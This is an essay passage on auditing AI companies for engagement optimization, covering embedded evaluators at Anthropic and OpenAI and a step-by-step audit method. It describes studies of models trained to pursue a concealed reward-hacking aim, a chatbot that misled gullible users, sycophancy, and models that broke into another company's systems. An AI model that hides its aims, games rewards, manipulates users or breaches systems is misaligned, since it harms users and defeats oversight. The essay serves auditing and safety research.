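*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access, using some terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send messages to a model and read its replies. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers other material about the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

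That last category is too broad for an engagement audit because a reward model, an experiment log and an email are evidence of different things. The table therefore divides the category.

| What the auditor can see | Facts it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Effect, if the auditor also studies users | Why the chatbot behaves as it does, and who knew |
| Model weights | Control, by showing that a trait can be turned up or down | Which reward produced the trait |
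| Training data and reward models | Control, and aim if the reward counts use directly | Whether anyone noticed harm |
| Experiment logs | Effect, and knowledge of harm if the company measured it | Why managers chose one version over another |
| Documents and staff | Aim and knowledge of harm | Whether the design worked as people believed |

An engagement auditor would probably learn more from a spreadsheet of A/B test results than from the model's weights, which companies guard most closely. The weights contain no record of the versions the company rejected or of how many users came back after using each version.

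Documents aren't enough either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because a model's outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system. A design document may describe a reward formula that engineers changed before the training run. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and it is wrong for questions of purpose, because the same clingy reply can have several causes.

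In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a company had trained its model.

### Looking for a planted aim

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the best-known test of whether such access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a chatbot a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it.

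The chatbot's aim was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 quirks that reward models supposedly had, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these quirks and to conceal its aim when asked. The chatbot also acted on quirks it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

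Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. They knew nothing about the aim or the training. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the chatbot and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data for odd patterns and used sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. They also tried to trick the chatbot, for example by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where it withheld less than in its own replies.

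The result suggests that more access helps, but only one team was restricted to messages, so the difference could reflect skill or luck. The task was also easier than a real audit because the training documents described the quirks in plain English, where a good search could find them. If a chatbot had learned to flatter people from thumbs-up ratings, the data would contain millions of ratings but no document explaining what the chatbot had learned from them.

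Later work supports that concern. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including undue deference to the user. Software auditors had more trouble with models that learned a behaviour from examples than with models that learned it from documents. They did best with tools that generated varied messages rather than tools that looked inside the model. Access to the weights may therefore help less than the 2025 result suggests. Automation also hasn't removed the need for people. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that a software auditor found the original planted aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it pooled findings from many attempts.

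These experiments test what a model has learned to pursue, which isn't the same as what its developer wanted. An engagement auditor with the reward code can read much of the developer's choice directly from it. The auditor needs this kind of investigation when the chatbot has learned a tactic that nobody chose. Williams and colleagues trained such a chatbot, which gave bad advice only to gullible users.

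### METR's staff at Anthropic

Since 2026, some AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which is called an embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to March, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. In the summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

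In a longer assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.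 Readers can at least tell where to be cautious, which readers of Project MIX could not.

This assessment also produced a comparison between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor overall. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

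The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and Anthropic handed over the private version voluntarily, so this case is hardly comparable to the tobacco scandal. But an engagement audit has to compare what a company publishes with what it writes for itself. METR did this within about three months, while Minnesota took almost four years to do it with the tobacco companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement that gives six METR staff "employee-like access". METR will publish its risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially. The arrangement covers risk from powerful models, and the published tasks don't include engagement.

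### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Duration and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
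| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to game rewards | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

None of the published scopes mentions engagement. Transluce's comes closest, because a test for manipulation might detect a chatbot that pressures people to stay. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's alignment tests and doesn't mention retention targets or launch decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend a wider programme, but even that starts with the monitoring, security and alignment of AI systems that companies use internally, though they want it to expand.

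The publication rules for outside testers have improved. The contract terms quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing, but Transluce now has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In an engagement audit, that could prevent it from publishing results about any rejected version of a chatbot.

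Apollo's use of what employees tell it is also restricted, under terms that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that best shows what people knew.

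Several safety researchers think the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

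The lack of Slack access is a serious gap when auditing for engagement optimization. Staff reportedly discussed the HH update's sycophancy in a Slack channel, and an assessor couldn't read those messages under the present rules.

Still, OpenAI has agreed to show outsiders much of what an engagement audit would need. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, evaluation results and intermediate versions of models. Apollo will test, among other claims, that "training did not incentivize subversion". An assessor testing whether training incentivized keeping people talking could start with many of the same records, and would mainly need to add product experiments and launch reviews.

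### An engagement audit, step by step

Suppose a companion app's developer says publicly that it doesn't optimize for time spent or return visits. The auditor first has to turn this into a claim that evidence could contradict. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's claims. Here the claim might be that since January, no measure of session length or return visits has influenced training, reply selection or the choice of which version to launch. The auditor then checks it against the system prompts, team targets and internal design documents. A team bonus that depends on 30-day retention, for example, would count against the claim.

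Next, the auditor recovers the reward that the company actually used by reading the code and settings saved from each training run and tracing every input to its source. A signal called "satisfaction" might turn out to be a prediction of whether the user will return tomorrow. To check the recovered formula, the auditor uses it to recalculate the logged scores of, say, 10,000 replies. If the results don't match, the formula is incomplete or the company has supplied the wrong version. Once they match, the auditor can work out the relative influence of each signal.

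Then the auditor removes the engagement signal and checks what changes. This takes little work if the app uses reply selection and the developer saved the candidate replies, because the auditor can set λ, the weight on return visits, to zero and rerun the selection. In the earlier example, the chatbot would wish the tired user good night instead of asking about her sister. But a different reply would have led to a different conversation, so the auditor also needs to run whole conversations with each version.

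If a signal was used in reinforcement learning, measuring its effect requires retraining the model. The auditor starts from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and trains it again without the signal, keeping the other rewards and the data the same. The company should also repeat the original training with the signal included. Otherwise, the auditor might attribute the effect of a difference in software or data to the signal.

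Simulated users of varying mood, age and history now talk to both versions, and each eventually tries to end the conversation. Graders mark any reply that discourages leaving, without knowing which version wrote it. The company would then have to run a live experiment that measures endorsed use, as described earlier, to find out how the difference affects people.

The auditor also examines past launches. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. Here, the finished model was chosen over competing candidates, and the auditor needs to see how they were compared.

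Auditors can learn what a company prioritizes from launches in which one version did better on use and another did better on well-being. Suppose there were 12 of these in two years, and the company chose the version with more use in 11. If the company had ignored both measures and each choice were like a coin toss, the chance of 11 or more such choices would be 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%. This is strong evidence of a pattern, but the chosen versions might also have been cheaper or more accurate. The auditor has to check those measures before concluding that the company chose these versions because they increased use.

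Interviews come last so that the auditor can ask about particular decisions. "Why did you launch version 7 on 3 March, when users of version 5 slept better?" is harder to deflect than "Do you optimize for engagement?", which is likely to get a rehearsed answer. The auditor should interview both the people who objected to the launch and those who approved it, without managers in the room, and compare their recollections with messages from the time.

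### How many conversations the comparison needs

Suppose the version trained without the engagement signal discourages leaving in 5% of conversations, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 8% in the version trained with it. A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed with each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.08. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions were the same, the test would falsely show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real rise of this size four times in five.

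n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The auditor therefore needs about 1,055 conversations with each version, or 2,110 in all, which software can produce quickly. Detecting a rise from 5% to only 6% would take about 8,150 per version, so the auditor should decide beforehand on the smallest rise worth detecting. For an app whose users say goodbye a million times a day, a rise of three percentage points means 30,000 more attempts a day to keep someone from leaving.

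Imperfect grading also increases the number of conversations needed. If graders catch 80% of the discouraging replies and wrongly flag 2% of the others, the apparent rates become 5.9% and 8.2%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to about 2.3, so the auditor needs about 1,880 conversations per version. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, so a thousand conversations with the same ten simulated people wouldn't be enough.

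Even a clear result shows only that two particular models differ. Because training involves chance, two runs with identical rewards can produce somewhat different chatbots. To attribute the difference to the engagement signal, the auditor needs several runs with the signal and several without. If one run costs $500,000 (an invented figure), three of each would cost $3 million. A smaller model would be cheaper to train, but the company could object that its real product behaves differently.

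### How an audit can fail

If the company has deleted the reward settings or training data, the auditor can't repeat the training run. Companies have ordinary reasons to delete old data, including privacy laws and storage costs, so missing data isn't proof of concealment. The agreement should require the company to keep reward settings, experiment results and launch reviews for a fixed period, and the auditor should report anything missing.

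Lawyers could also shield research from disclosure, as they did for the cigarette companies. In American courts, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outside auditor usually gives up the privilege, so its lawyers have a sound reason to refuse. The company could agree in advance to treat product experiments as ordinary business records, whoever ordered them. The auditor could publish the number and general subjects of any documents still withheld.

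A single training signal may mix several goals. A thumbs-up, for example, can reward a correct answer, a kind one or a flattering one. If the auditor removes the signal and the chatbot becomes less clingy but also less useful, the company can fairly argue that the signal was there for usefulness. To separate usefulness from flattery, independent graders could score a sample of rated replies for accuracy and flattery. If flattery predicts a thumbs-up among equally accurate replies, the signal rewards flattery, whatever the company intended. The auditor can then test a version of the signal that corrects for flattery.

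An audit with a narrow scope can mislead even if nobody lies. A company whose assessors examined its models for sabotage can truthfully advertise that independent experts inspected its training, even if none of them asked about user retention. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, made a similar point in a post quoted by NPR, writing that auditors need access like an employee's, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

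Delays in publication can also weaken an audit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use. The argument is weaker for a reward that makes an AI companion clingy, since users who know about it can protect themselves.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

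An auditor who depends on a company for money may hesitate to offend it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it received free use of the company's models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. OpenAI has previously offered to pay its outside testers, and says no payment ever depended on the results.

Refusing payment doesn't solve the problem, because access is valuable in itself and the company can withdraw it. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has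 over it.

The criticism is right about power, but METR's record since then suggests that it can disagree with Anthropic. It publicly questioned part of the company's risk report and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded evaluator reported something that threatened a company's main source of revenue, as an engagement audit might.

Goodfire's case raises more concern. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful, but its main audience is the team Goodfire examines.

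Banking offers a better model, and both Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his critics have drawn the comparison. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal examiners, but they can't choose or dismiss them. A regulator could fund engagement audits the same way and assign the auditors. The Meta settlement goes part of the way, since the states and the company must agree on the auditor. Independent auditors would also need skill. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, calls for expertise and repeatable tests alongside access.

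### Secrecy and users' privacy

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators may also work for competing companies, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI, and can't forget what they learned at one when they work for another. Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information but calls both incidents near-misses.

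Most of these risks are manageable. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting staff, supervising their work, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors could run almost any test on a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy its weights. An engagement auditor could also leave details useful to a rival out of its published findings. For example, it could report that removing the return-visit signal cut discouraging replies from 8% to 5%, which would inform the public without revealing much about how to build a better model. A rival would learn more from a table showing which signals raised retention and by how much, so the company has a fair claim to keep that confidential for a time.

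Users' privacy needs stronger protection, because the people in the chat logs never agreed to the audit. The auditor can do much of the work with company records and simulated conversations. When the audit needs data from real conversations, for example to see how the chatbot treats people after a year, the auditor can write an analysis program that runs on the company's computers. The auditor would receive only totals covering at least, say, a hundred users.

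Under this arrangement, the auditor has to trust to some extent that the company ran the program on the real data. The auditor can check by secretly opening a few dozen ordinary accounts months earlier and keeping a private record of every message. If the company's logs for those accounts don't match that record, the auditor shouldn't rely on the totals.
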